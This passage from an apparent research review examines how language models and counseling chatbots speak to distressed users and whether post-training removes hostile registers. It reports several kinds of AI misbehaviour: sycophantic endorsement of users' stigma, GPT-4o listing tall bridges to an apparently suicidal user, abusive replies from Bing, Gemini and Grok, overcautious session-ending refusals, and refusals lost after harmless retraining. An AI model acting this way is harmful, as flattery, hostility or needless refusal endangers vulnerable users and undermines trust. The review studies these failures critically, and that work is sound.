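Both versions of the model scored as more negative than the therapists, but the choice of exchanges nearly guaranteed that. Each therapist's reply had to contain a positive word, so a second therapist answering the same remarks would probably have scored lower too. The sentiment scores also rate some good replies as negative. One caregiver described telling quarreling relatives that the situation was about their mother, not about them. The therapist praised this as healthy. The retrained model said it must have been stressful for many people, which Wang and colleagues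 count as negative, though it is sympathetic. Still, retraining did move the scores part of the way toward the therapists', much further for adjectives than for joy.

Das and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on 27 Reddit forums about mental health, including ones for grief, loneliness and combat trauma. They skipped this step for DialoGPT, which had already been trained on Reddit text. Then they trained both models on 904 of their counseling transcripts, from a video library published by Alexander Street Press. In the version that worked best, the model was also trained to tell the counselor's real next turn from a random line in another conversation, which pushes it to stay on the subject.

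The best model beat the human baseline, 16.8 to 12.2, on one automatic measure, the overlap of word pairs with the counselor's actual reply. A psychiatrist and a psychologist were less impressed when they read 30 short conversations, ten from each of three models, and rated them for communication, basic therapy skills and overall competence. They strongly preferred DialoGPT's conversations to GPT-2's, but they saw mostly generic advice or information, and some of the advice was unhealthy. Agreement between the two raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.286, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

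Das and colleagues give an example of a failed conversation in which a person trying to drink less mentions having tried marijuana and not liking it. The model's reply includes praise for drinking less, a remark that not everyone likes marijuana, and a suggestion that there are plenty of other things to try. This is followed by a claim that there are safe ways to go back to marijuana. An addiction counselor would reject this reply, but a measure of hostility would not flag it because its tone is friendly throughout.

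Das and colleagues link the unhealthy advice to the Reddit text. That is plausible, since peers on a forum might well talk about drugs this way, but all three models the clinicians judged were trained on both Reddit and the transcripts. Judging a version not trained on Reddit would have tested the idea. The conversations are also too few, and the users in them too polite, to show whether DialoGPT had stopped agreeing with hostile remarks or simply received none.

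### Dialogues that experts wrote

Therabot's makers concluded that they had been using the wrong data and wrote their own. For each dialogue, one expert describes a patient's problem and writes the reply an ideal Therabot would give, based on treatments that have worked in randomized trials. A second expert reviews the dialogue before it goes into the training set. Jacobson told Moe that more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on this. About six months before ChatGPT appeared, the team judged 90% of replies personalized and consistent with the evidence, up from 10% after training on the videos.

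The improvement is large, but better dialogues may not explain all of it. The team worked on Therabot for several years, during which language models improved rapidly, and it replaced the underlying model more than once. The team also rated the replies itself, and Jacobson didn't say how many it rated or by what criteria. A controlled test would train copies of the same model separately on each of the three kinds of text and have outside clinicians rate the results.

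The written dialogues do let the developers choose a register instead of inheriting one. In Hepburn's *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, an episode of the podcast *CrisisTalk*, Jacobson says the team trained Therabot not to express anything about itself. If a user says "I love you", it asks what makes the user feel that way. The forum model did nearly the opposite, responding to a user's depression by saying it was depressed too.

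Jacobson also told Hepburn that the versions in the clinical trial were Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models that his team had retrained. In Heinz's account in Valley News, the team trained its own model from scratch. Jacobson's account is more specific and probably more reliable. If it is correct, Therabot was built on a model that had already learned from the web, and retraining on the experts' dialogues may have masked the web's registers rather than removed them.

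### The Therabot trial

Of these projects, only Therabot has a published clinical trial. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

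All three groups of users improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in eating disorder concerns. These percentages measure change among users alone, and part of that change might have happened without Therabot. On average, users sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

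Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice. The 106 users sent about 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. Heinz and colleagues mention no insulting or mocking replies in their summary. This is some of the best evidence available that a retrained model can talk with ill people for hours without reproducing the worst language of the web, although a count of corrections would not include replies that were only cold.

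The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it showed only that Therabot was better than waiting, and people on the list knew they were getting nothing yet. Heinz and colleagues call for an active control group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Jacobson as saying the results are comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial did not include therapists for comparison. Staff also read every message in near real time, which no mass-market chatbot could offer. Jacobson told Moe that the trial was a decent size for early work but not convincing enough to justify a release, and in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in research studies.

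Nobody in the trial used a general assistant or a version of Therabot trained on forums or videos. So the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the way Therabot talks, rather than from the exercises it recommends or from having something to talk to every day.

### Dialogues that models wrote

Few teams can afford 100,000 hours of expert writing, so many of the counseling models of 2025 and 2026 were trained on dialogues that other language models produced. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), a project in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, describes a typical procedure. Mistral Large wrote both the therapist's and the patient's lines in 100 conversations of 25 turns, while DeepSeek-Chat checked the responses and sent weak ones back. The author reviewed the transcripts, kept the 50 that scored highest on empathy and faithfulness to the therapy, and used them to train a Llama model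 with 3 billion parameters.

Other projects generate more text and plan it in different ways. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) produces conversations between therapist and client from questionnaires. *MAGneT* (2025) coordinates several models to write each session. It starts from 150 invented clients, each in three versions with a positive, neutral or negative attitude toward counseling. It keeps each client entirely in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the overlap in Wang and colleagues' data. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) starts from diagrams of a client's psychology and produces 14,597 examples, each pairing a conversation with a reply.

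These projects make better comparisons than the older studies because they retrain the same model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on competing sets of dialogues. *Graph2Counsel* also uses the same training settings for every version it trains. The sets still differ in size, from 8,840 pairs in MAGneT's to 28,434 in that of *Roleplaying with Structure*, and in how much of the preceding conversation they include with each reply.

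Synthetic dialogue avoids two failures that Therabot's makers ran into, because its counselors don't express despair or say "Mm-hm" for five turns. But the text is in the register of the assistant that wrote it, so a model trained on it learns an assistant's version of how counselors speak. The same is true of some data sets built on real sessions. Psych8k, one of the comparison sets in *Roleplaying with Structure*, consists of real counseling interactions that GPT-4 rewrote. The rewriting makes them easier to train on, but it probably also replaces much of the way the counselors spoke.

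*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compares ten real, partly real and synthetic counseling data sets and concludes that the synthetic ones miss how people in counseling respond to each other over the course of a session. The cause is hard to isolate because existing sets differ at once in their prompts, models, source material and style of therapy. In *CounselTraj*, Qi (2026) objects that many synthetic dialogues are brief and lack the structure of a full session. He instead learns the order of moves, such as when a counselor asks and when a client explains, from role-plays by human counselors, then has a model write long conversations that follow that order. The resulting set contains more than 10,000 dialogues in Chinese.

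That method takes the sequence from people but leaves the wording to a model. PsyDial, a Chinese data set and one of the ten in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, instead keeps the real counselors' turns and has a model rewrite only the client's. This preserves the counselor's register, which developers most want the model to learn, and replaces the words of the client, whose privacy is most at risk. It can't protect the client completely, because a good counselor often repeats what the client has just said.

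## What deployed assistants say in sensitive conversations

The retrained counseling models have mostly stayed in research studies, while large numbers of people confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Nearly a quarter of American adults use language models for mental health support, according to a survey that Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) cite in *What Users Cannot See*. Outsiders can read these assistants' replies to measure how often a hostile register appears after post-training, but they can rarely determine what caused a bad reply because they can't vary how companies train the assistants.

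### Less anger, more sadness

Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) made the largest direct comparison with forum users in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They used 24,114 posts from 55 Reddit mental health forums, written between January 2018 and March 2024, and 138,758 replies from forum users. They gave the text of each post to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and collected one reply. They also gave the posts to two openly available models, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B, whose replies differed from the forum users' in ways very similar to GPT-4-Turbo's.

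To compare the replies, they used LIWC, a program that counts how often words from set categories occur in a text. These are some of the differences between GPT-4-Turbo and the forum users:

| Word category | GPT-4-Turbo relative to forum users |
|---|---|
| Anger | −90% |
| Sadness | +74% |
| Swearing | −99% |
| Internet slang | −97% |
| First person singular ("I", "me") | −70% |
| Second person ("you") | +39% |
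| Certainty | −58% |
| Health | +207% |

Swearing and slang nearly disappear, which is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo does not answer distressed people in the ordinary register of Reddit. The anger figure is harder to interpret because a word count, like a toxicity score, can flag a kind reply and miss a dismissive one. "Your father had no right to hit you, and I'm furious for you" adds to the anger score, and a reply that names the writer's grief adds to the sadness score without being gloomy. The 90% and 74% figures therefore describe vocabulary, and the drop in actual hostility could be larger or smaller.

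The forum users were also a fairly gentle comparison group. One of the 55 forums was r/SuicideWatch, whose rules prohibit trolling, guilt-tripping and "tough love", and whose moderators delete replies that break them. Replies on a moderated support forum are a stricter standard for judging an assistant's angry language than general web text.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the low anger reflects moderation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output so developers can train against it. That is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing an assistant with its base model.

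GPT-4-Turbo's replies were formal and repetitive. Classifiers rated them 30% more formal, 18% more polite and 19% more empathetic than forum users' replies, although the empathy classifier was trained on people's reactions to news stories. They took about eleven years of schooling to read, compared with seven for the users' replies, and varied much less from one post to another. In a close reading of 50 posts, the same advice kept recurring, such as consulting a professional or joining a support group. The model answered some detailed accounts of a person's struggles by saying it was unable to help and recommending that they talk to a healthcare professional or a family member. When one person wrote about wanting to stop digging ingrown hairs out of their legs, it mistakenly congratulated them on getting their face picking under control.

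*Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, a 2026 article in *JMIR AI* by Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, collected 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch and tested replies from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. It is not the published version of the earlier study, although the two look alike and share one author, Saha. GPT-4o's replies were again less varied than the users'. But when the prompt included the most context about the post, the model and the users had nearly the same empathy scores, so the empathy advantage in the earlier study may not be general.

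In their data, the median comment on r/SuicideWatch was 11 words long, and 19.5% of posts had no comments. An assistant would have given the people who wrote those posts a reply, though a bland one.

### Advice before questions

Professionals hold assistants to a different standard than forum users do, and they complain mostly about advice. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, a user's family objects to his girlfriend. In the other, a user describes depression and social anxiety and then becomes suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots replied in writing to every message. The chatbots included the May 2024 versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and the companion apps Replika and Pi. Two raters then coded what each reply did.

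| Average over both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

Some of the gap in suggestions may come from length, since the chatbots wrote 3.6 times as many words and a longer message has more room for advice. Length can't explain the gap in questions, because the chatbots asked for elaboration half as often as the therapists despite writing far more.

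The therapists also read six of the chatbot conversations and commented on the replies as they went. They praised the validation and the way the chatbots reflected the user's feelings back. They disliked advice that came before the user had said how long the couple had been together or what the family's culture was. One therapist called ChatGPT's suggestions to relax and eat properly "so generic" and said they felt dismissive. A user can therefore feel brushed off by a consistently warm reply if it would have suited anyone.

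In the suicide scenario, only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call, and two of those gave it two messages late. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and Replika wrote that there were many reasons to stick around. The therapists found the chatbots bossy about family matters and too tentative in an emergency, which is the reverse of what therapists try to do.

The therapists knew the replies came from chatbots, which may have made them harsher, and the models are now more than two years old. The script was also fixed, so a chatbot that asked a good question never got an answer. But none of the seven themes drawn from the therapists' comments was about insults or mockery.

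For *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) took 27 text sessions in which trained volunteers had counseled real users, who later agreed to publish them. They then fed the users' messages to an OpenAI GPT model with instructions to use the same method, cognitive behavioral therapy. Volunteers on the counseling platform had refined those instructions over a year and 109 practice sessions. Three licensed psychologists rated all 54 sessions on a standard scale from 0 (incompetent) to 6 (excellent), without being told whether the counselor was a human or the model.

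The model scored higher than the volunteers on setting an agenda (3.2 to 2.4), because the volunteers tended to wander off topic. It scored lower on understanding the user (3.4 to 4.4), collaboration (2.9 to 4.1) and guiding users toward their own conclusions (2.5 to 3.9). The psychologists described the model as lecturing, imposing one-size-fits-all solutions and agreeing too readily with unhealthy beliefs. Part of the gap in collaboration comes from the method, since the users had written their messages to a human and could not react to the model's replies.

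The coldest replies in this study came when the model was being cautious. When a user mentioned depression, self-harm or suicide, the model abruptly ended the session and told the user to seek professional help, without giving a crisis line. In one session it repeated the same sentence while the user kept pleading. One psychologist wrote that a person distressed by rejection had been met with more rejection. Nothing in these replies resembles a forum quarrel, and safety training or the volunteers' instructions are more likely sources, although the study did not test this. The human volunteers made the opposite mistake by continuing with problems beyond their training, and one described self-harm as a common response to stress.

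### Stigma in a polite reply

Stigma is harder to hear than rudeness, because a model can treat a person with schizophrenia as dangerous in a calm and considerate tone.

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, took their test from a long-running survey of the American public. They showed models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, in 72 versions that varied the person's gender, race and education. Each was followed by multiple-choice questions, such as how willing the model would be to work closely with this person or have them marry into the family. GPT-4o gave a stigmatizing answer 38% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, 75%. Both gave such answers even with a system prompt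 based on clinical guidelines. Alcohol dependence and schizophrenia drew more stigma than depression from almost every model, and the daily troubles drew no stigma.

These percentages come from survey questions about a third person, not from conversations with people confiding in the model, so GPT-4o's 38% is not the share of such people it stigmatizes. The question about having someone marry into the family also doesn't apply to a model, which has no family. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict other behavior.

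In their second experiment, which was closer to conversation, they wrote ten messages that a person with suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive symptoms might send, and checked whether the replies met clinical guidelines. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time. In one message, the user mentioned losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters. GPT-4o courteously said it was sorry about the job and listed some bridges, which could get a suicidal user killed. When the user claimed to be dead, all the language models politely invited the user to say more, but none said that the user was alive, which could leave the delusion in place.

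*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar et al., 2026), by researchers at the online therapy company BetterHelp, extended the test to eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It added four conditions and had each model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The more capable Claude models chose fewer stigmatizing answers, but their reasoning contained stigmatizing statements about as often as before. In one example, a model accepted a depressed woman into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would have been a reason to refuse.

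Some of these labels are debatable. The researchers counted it as stigma when a model wrote that a man "shows signs of an eating disorder", although they had written his description to depict one. Claude Opus 4.5 also did most of the labeling, including of its own reasoning, which received unusually few labels on the daily-troubles cases. Its labels closely matched the clinicians' in a check on 100 examples, so the general finding is probably right, but the ranking of models is less certain.

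Some evidence suggests that models inherit such stigma from what people write. Their ordering of conditions resembles public prejudice, with most of the fear of violence directed at schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. Sankar and colleagues also found similar patterns in models from four companies, which they suggest may reflect shared training data. But companies also share post-training methods, and nobody has trained matched models with and without the suspected text, so the explanation remains a guess.

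No model's reasoning attributed mental illness to weak character or described it as hopeless, although blaming weak character is among the most common forms of stigma in surveys of the public. If the models were simply repeating popular talk, these ideas should have appeared, though post-training may have suppressed them or the questions may have failed to draw them out. The stigma that did appear resembled clinical language more than social media comments. It often involved treating ordinary troubles as symptoms, and it was more frequent when the model had instructions to act as a therapist.

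A polite reply that carries stigma may therefore reflect a belief learned from the training text, but it is not an example of the hostile register. Stigmatizing beliefs and hostile language can have different sources in that text and may need different remedies. For example, a filter that removed every insult from a corpus would still leave in a courteous article on why landlords should be wary of psychiatric patients.

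### Stigma as agreement

Much of the stigma in conversations seems to come from the user. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built *SDARE-Bench* from invented requests for advice, including 1,138 from a single user, and discarded any request that at least one of five harmful-content detectors flagged. The remaining prejudice was therefore polite, such as assuming that someone's illness makes them unreliable. They tested eight models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and trained a classifier on experts' labels to judge the replies.

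On average, 31% of the replies to single users expressed stigma, but the rate depended on the user's role:

| The user | Replies expressing stigma |
|---|---|
| Expresses stigma toward someone else | 69.0% |
| Supports another person's stigma | 63.5% |
| Expresses stigma toward themselves | 25.0% |
| Is the target of someone else's stigma | 12.8% |

When the request contained no stigma, the models almost never introduced it. Across all eight models, the classifier flagged only 11 such replies to single users and 3 in group chats. This pattern resembles the agreement with offensive comments that Baheti and colleagues found in DialoGPT and GPT-3, but in polite language. Fong and colleagues interpret it as possible sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to side with the user.

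The third row matters most for someone in distress. Users who stigmatized themselves received a stigmatizing reply about twice as often as users stigmatized by others. The man who hid his job loss and feels like a fraud belongs in that row. An agreeable model might affirm his low opinion of himself even without using a hostile register.

### Support that endorses

Chi and colleagues measured agreement in a much newer assistant, GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model. They had it answer each of 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums for venting and advice, once with no instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then checked nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviors, which fell into three groups.

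Soothing behaviors, such as validating a feeling, each appeared in 80–93% of replies. Reframing behaviors, such as offering another interpretation or gently disagreeing, appeared in 68–85%. Endorsing behaviors, such as agreeing with the user's account of who was to blame, appeared in 19–40%. Asking the model to act as a friend increased endorsement and reduced reframing, while asking it to act as a therapist did the opposite. Both roles increased soothing.

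Endorsement is sometimes deserved because the user is right. If someone's partner has hit them, a reply that avoids taking sides would be worse. Chi and colleagues did not judge whether each endorsement was deserved, so the 19–40% range is an upper limit on this kind of flattery. Their two clinically trained raters also agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). The difference between the roles is firmer evidence because every role answered the same posts.

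Ordinary readers often fail to notice endorsement. In a separate test with 94 adults, the majority vote identified 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. Readers also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. A developer who rewards the replies that people like would therefore have little protection against unearned agreement, though those people would presumably penalize insults immediately. Such feedback could make an assistant both gentler and more flattering.

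### What developers report

OpenAI has published more figures about sensitive conversations than these outside studies could collect, but it chose both the tests and the definition of a good answer. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut replies falling short of the company's desired behavior by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the scores on OpenAI's tests:

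| Test conversations | Compliant before | Compliant after | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |

OpenAI built the tests behind the 27% figure around cases that its models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the figure does not mean that ChatGPT had been failing three-quarters of its psychotic users. For real traffic, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates a 65% reduction in non-compliant replies about mental health. The share of bad replies that remains depends on the starting rate. A 65% reduction would lower a rate of 2% to 0.7%, or a rate of 20% to 7%.

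When clinicians compared replies to difficult mental health conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired ones from the updated model, a smaller improvement than the other estimate of 65%. The difference may come from harder conversations or stricter judges, and it is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

OpenAI's targets were psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on the assistant. A contemptuous reply would presumably fail such a test, but so would a kind one that encouraged a delusion. The totals don't separate the two, so they can't be used to estimate hostility. OpenAI's later post, *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, describes safety summaries that help the assistant notice risk building up over many messages. Most of the outside studies would miss such a buildup, since Saha's and Chi's teams examined only the first reply.

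### Bing, Gemini and Grok

Open hostility from assistants is known mainly from incidents that users published, three of which are well documented. These are best read as case reports, which can show that such hostility is possible but not how often it happens.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of testers. When one tester asked for showtimes for the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022. After he corrected it, it told him he had not been "a good user". Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, talked with it for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. The chatbot told him that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy.

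Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes tried to match the tone of the user's questions. The company soon limited sessions to five turns. Dinan and colleagues had measured the same tone matching in older chatbots. This explanation fits Roose's conversation, in which he had invited dark answers, but it fits the *Avatar* quarrel less well because that user was mostly polite.

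Bing's sulking and threatening language probably came from pretraining. But the same family of model, GPT-4, reached ChatGPT users a month later without a comparable run of reports, so the difference must lie largely in post-training, hidden instructions or the way Microsoft deployed it. Bing could also read web pages during a conversation, including news stories about its own hostile replies, so some of the hostile text may have reached it long after pretraining.

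The Gemini case is the closest of the three to a sensitive conversation. In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's assistant for homework on the problems of aging adults, including elder abuse. After many ordinary answers, it responded to a pasted question by addressing him as "human", calling him a burden on society and asking him to die. Reddy told CBS News that the message frightened him. His sister, who was with him, worried about what it could do to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm.

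Google called the reply nonsensical, said it violated company policies and said it had taken action to prevent similar ones. It gave no technical cause. "Nonsensical" seems the wrong word, since the message was fluent and its theme of people as a burden fit the homework. The long run of text about neglect and abuse may have made a hostile register more likely, until a chance choice of words led the reply into it. The opening sounds more like a villainous machine in science fiction than a Reddit user, so even if the register came from pretraining, it may not have come from forums. Google could have tested this by running the same conversation thousands of times on the assistant and on its base model, but it published no such test, so the cause is unknown.

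The best evidence about a trigger comes from Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse about other users. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the instructions sent with each request, which it said had been live for about 16 hours. The added lines described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people and instructed it to reply like a human and reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. The company removed the lines and said the underlying language model was not at fault.

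If that account is accurate, a few sentences of instruction brought out a register that the model's training had kept rare, which fits the definition of masking. This also qualifies xAI's defense, because instructions can only bring out what a model is able to write. But Grok's input included hateful posts, and it may have copied some of their language, as the rule-based chatbot Kuki did when it repeated users' insults. Social media is a plausible source of the language Grok didn't copy, because xAI has used public posts on X to train it. No one outside the company has compared versions of Grok trained with and without those posts.

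None of the three conversations was with someone seeking emotional support. Roose was probing the system, Reddy was doing homework, and Grok was posting in public to people who were often trying to provoke it. The incidents show that assistants can still produce extreme hostility after post-training, but they are weak evidence that a user's distress triggers it. Research on how emotional conversations shift a model away from its assistant persona addresses that question more directly.

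### Why small studies miss rare replies

No study has published a rate for open hostility from a current assistant toward distressed users. The closest evidence is from Kursuncu and colleagues, whose raters found nothing toxic in 350 replies from each of two older assistants before retraining. If the replies were independent, each assistant's true rate could still be as high as about 3/350, or 0.9%, with 95% confidence. Hostility toward anxious users was therefore probably rarer than one reply in a hundred, even in those models, while endorsement and stigma appear in tens of percent of replies in the newer tests.

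Below that limit, the studies can say very little. Suppose that an assistant writes one openly hostile reply in every 100,000 sensitive exchanges. This table gives the chance that a sample of each size would contain at least one, if every reply carried the same risk:

| Sample | Replies | Chance of at least one hostile reply |
|---|---|---|
| Scholich and colleagues, all seven chatbots | about 77 | 0.08% |
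| Chi and colleagues | 8,930 | 9% |
| Saha and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 24,114 | 21% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance | 300,000 | 95% |

At the same rate, about one in 100,000, a service handling ten million sensitive exchanges a week would produce about 100 hostile replies. A study can therefore accurately report that it found no hostility, even if the assistant insults someone every day.

The risk probably varies from reply to reply. If an assistant's hostility builds up over long sessions, as Microsoft said of Bing, even a sample of a million first replies might not include any. The users most likely to provoke it are also uncommon. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a 2026 audit of 777,000 English conversations with chatbots, estimates that users direct hostility at the assistant in 0.90% of cases. Signs of a mental health emergency are rarer.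 OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If user hostility and these signs were unrelated, about one message in a million would show both. They may well be related, since people in a crisis can be angry, but a random sample of ordinary size would still contain almost no messages with both.

Larger samples bring a different problem, false alarms, because researchers have to search them with automatic detectors. In the audit of user hostility, the detectors flagged 3.0%, and correcting for false alarms reduced that to 0.90%, so about seven in ten flags were wrong. The share of false alarms rises as the target gets rarer. If one reply in 100,000 were a real case, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case, and people would have to read them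 all.

Published incidents can't show how often assistants respond badly, because nobody knows how many conversations they were drawn from. They also overrepresent extreme responses, since a message telling a student to die makes the news while a slightly contemptuous answer to a widower probably goes unreported.

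## Whether post-training removes hostile registers: tests of behavior

Current assistants rarely give hostile replies, but that alone doesn't show whether post-training removed the hostile register or only masked it. Researchers can try to bring the register back by putting the model in an unusual context, such as a long stretch of text in that register, or by retraining it modestly on harmless text. They can also train a comparison model without the hostile text. If post-training removes the register, a model pretrained on the hostile text should behave like the comparison model, even in unusual contexts and after retraining.

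Most of the experiments closest to these tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not what tone they use. Models learn to refuse in post-training, but they pick up hostile registers in pretraining. A model that stops refusing after retraining may still be courteous as it explains how to forge a prescription. The loss of refusals therefore shows that post-training can be shallow, but not that a hostile register has survived it.

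### What post-training does to style

Post-training changes much more than the rate of rude words. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and film scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and asked them to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the models' text with the second passage, using 66 of Biber's linguistic features.

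GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times. Comparing the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 is most useful because each pair shares its pretraining. The base models stayed close to human rates on most features, while the assistants wrote the same dense, noun-heavy prose as GPT-4o, even when continuing informal speech. A simple classifier could tell the assistants' texts from human ones well over 90% of the time, compared with about 75% for the base models. The larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

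Some obscenities were more than 100 times rarer in the Llama assistants' writing than in the human texts. This is consistent with post-training either masking hostile registers or removing them. The study dropped every text for which any of the models refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. If the dropped texts were coarser than the rest, the study lost some of its most useful evidence on hostile language.

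This is a context test of casual style, and masking alone does not easily explain why the assistants failed to match the style. Suppose the first passage has 25 sentences, each ten times as likely in casual writing as in assistant prose. If the sentences count independently, the passage multiplies the odds of the casual register by 10²⁵ in the mixture formula. With the slower growth that Bigelow and colleagues measured, the factor is still 10⁵ at the illustrative α of 0.5. If post-training had only lowered the casual register's weight, that much evidence should usually have restored it. Post-training may also have changed how the model writes once it is in the register.

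But the chat request may itself have been a strong cue for the assistants to use an assistant's register throughout. The Llama assistants sometimes began "Here is the continuation of the text…", as an assistant would. To rule out this effect of the request, researchers would have to let the assistants continue the raw text without one.

Other comparisons show a change in the same direction. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, the model that matched human style best overall was a base model, Llama 3.1. On some texts, an instruction-tuned model's scores clustered at nearly the same point. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), by the same team, adds that every model drifts in its own way, so there is no single "AI language". *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer assistants used a narrower range of grammar and especially of vocabulary than either people or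 older base models, though that comparison doesn't separate the effect of post-training from that of using newer models. The pattern seems to continue in recent assistants. When *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate individual reviewers, each model's reviews formed their own cluster, and those of GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were relatively far from the human ones. That finding comes from a t-SNE plot, which distorts long distances, so the separate clusters are better evidence than the gaps between them.

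None of these studies measured hostility toward a reader. The closest result on hostile text comes from an older study, in which Gehman and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on nontoxic text and found that toxic prompts still led to toxic continuations far more often than neutral prompts did.

The change in style matters for sensitive conversations even if the hostile register is permanently gone. A counselor might tell the man who lost his job, "You've been carrying this alone for three weeks." An assistant that uses many nominalizations might write, "Job loss can lead to feelings of isolation, disruption of sleep and a reduction in self-worth." The second reply is polite and accurate, but it sounds like a leaflet. It is an invented example with the features that Reinhart and colleagues counted.

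### Harmless retraining and lost refusals

A fair test of harmless retraining needs text with nothing hostile or dangerous in it, such as arithmetic, which rules out the r/Anxiety experiment.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on differently prepared web text, then gave them all similar instruction tuning that included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this tuning, the models refused most such requests. The team then trained them on grade-school math problems and tested them again.

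To prepare the text, the team used a classifier to score pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a Llama model rewrite moderately harmful pages as educational text, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, and wrote moral lessons based on those dialogues. They also inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful passages so that the model would learn to represent such passages differently. As the model writes, a program can look one step ahead and discard the continuations most likely to produce the tag.

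| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after math training |
|---|---|
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Ordinary web pages | 38.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

A small amount of further training on arithmetic nearly quadrupled the rate of harmful answers from the models with ordinary pretraining. Maini and colleagues conclude that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that later training redirects harmful behavior without erasing it.

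Another model was trained with the tags only during fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. It answered about 30% of the harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model trained with the tags during pretraining. The gap probably overstates the importance of timing, because the 8% model had apparently also been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. If so, the fairer baselines are 38.8% for the late tags and 20% for the early ones. Against those baselines, late tags cut the rate by about a quarter and early tags by about 60%, so marking harmful text early still has a clear advantage.

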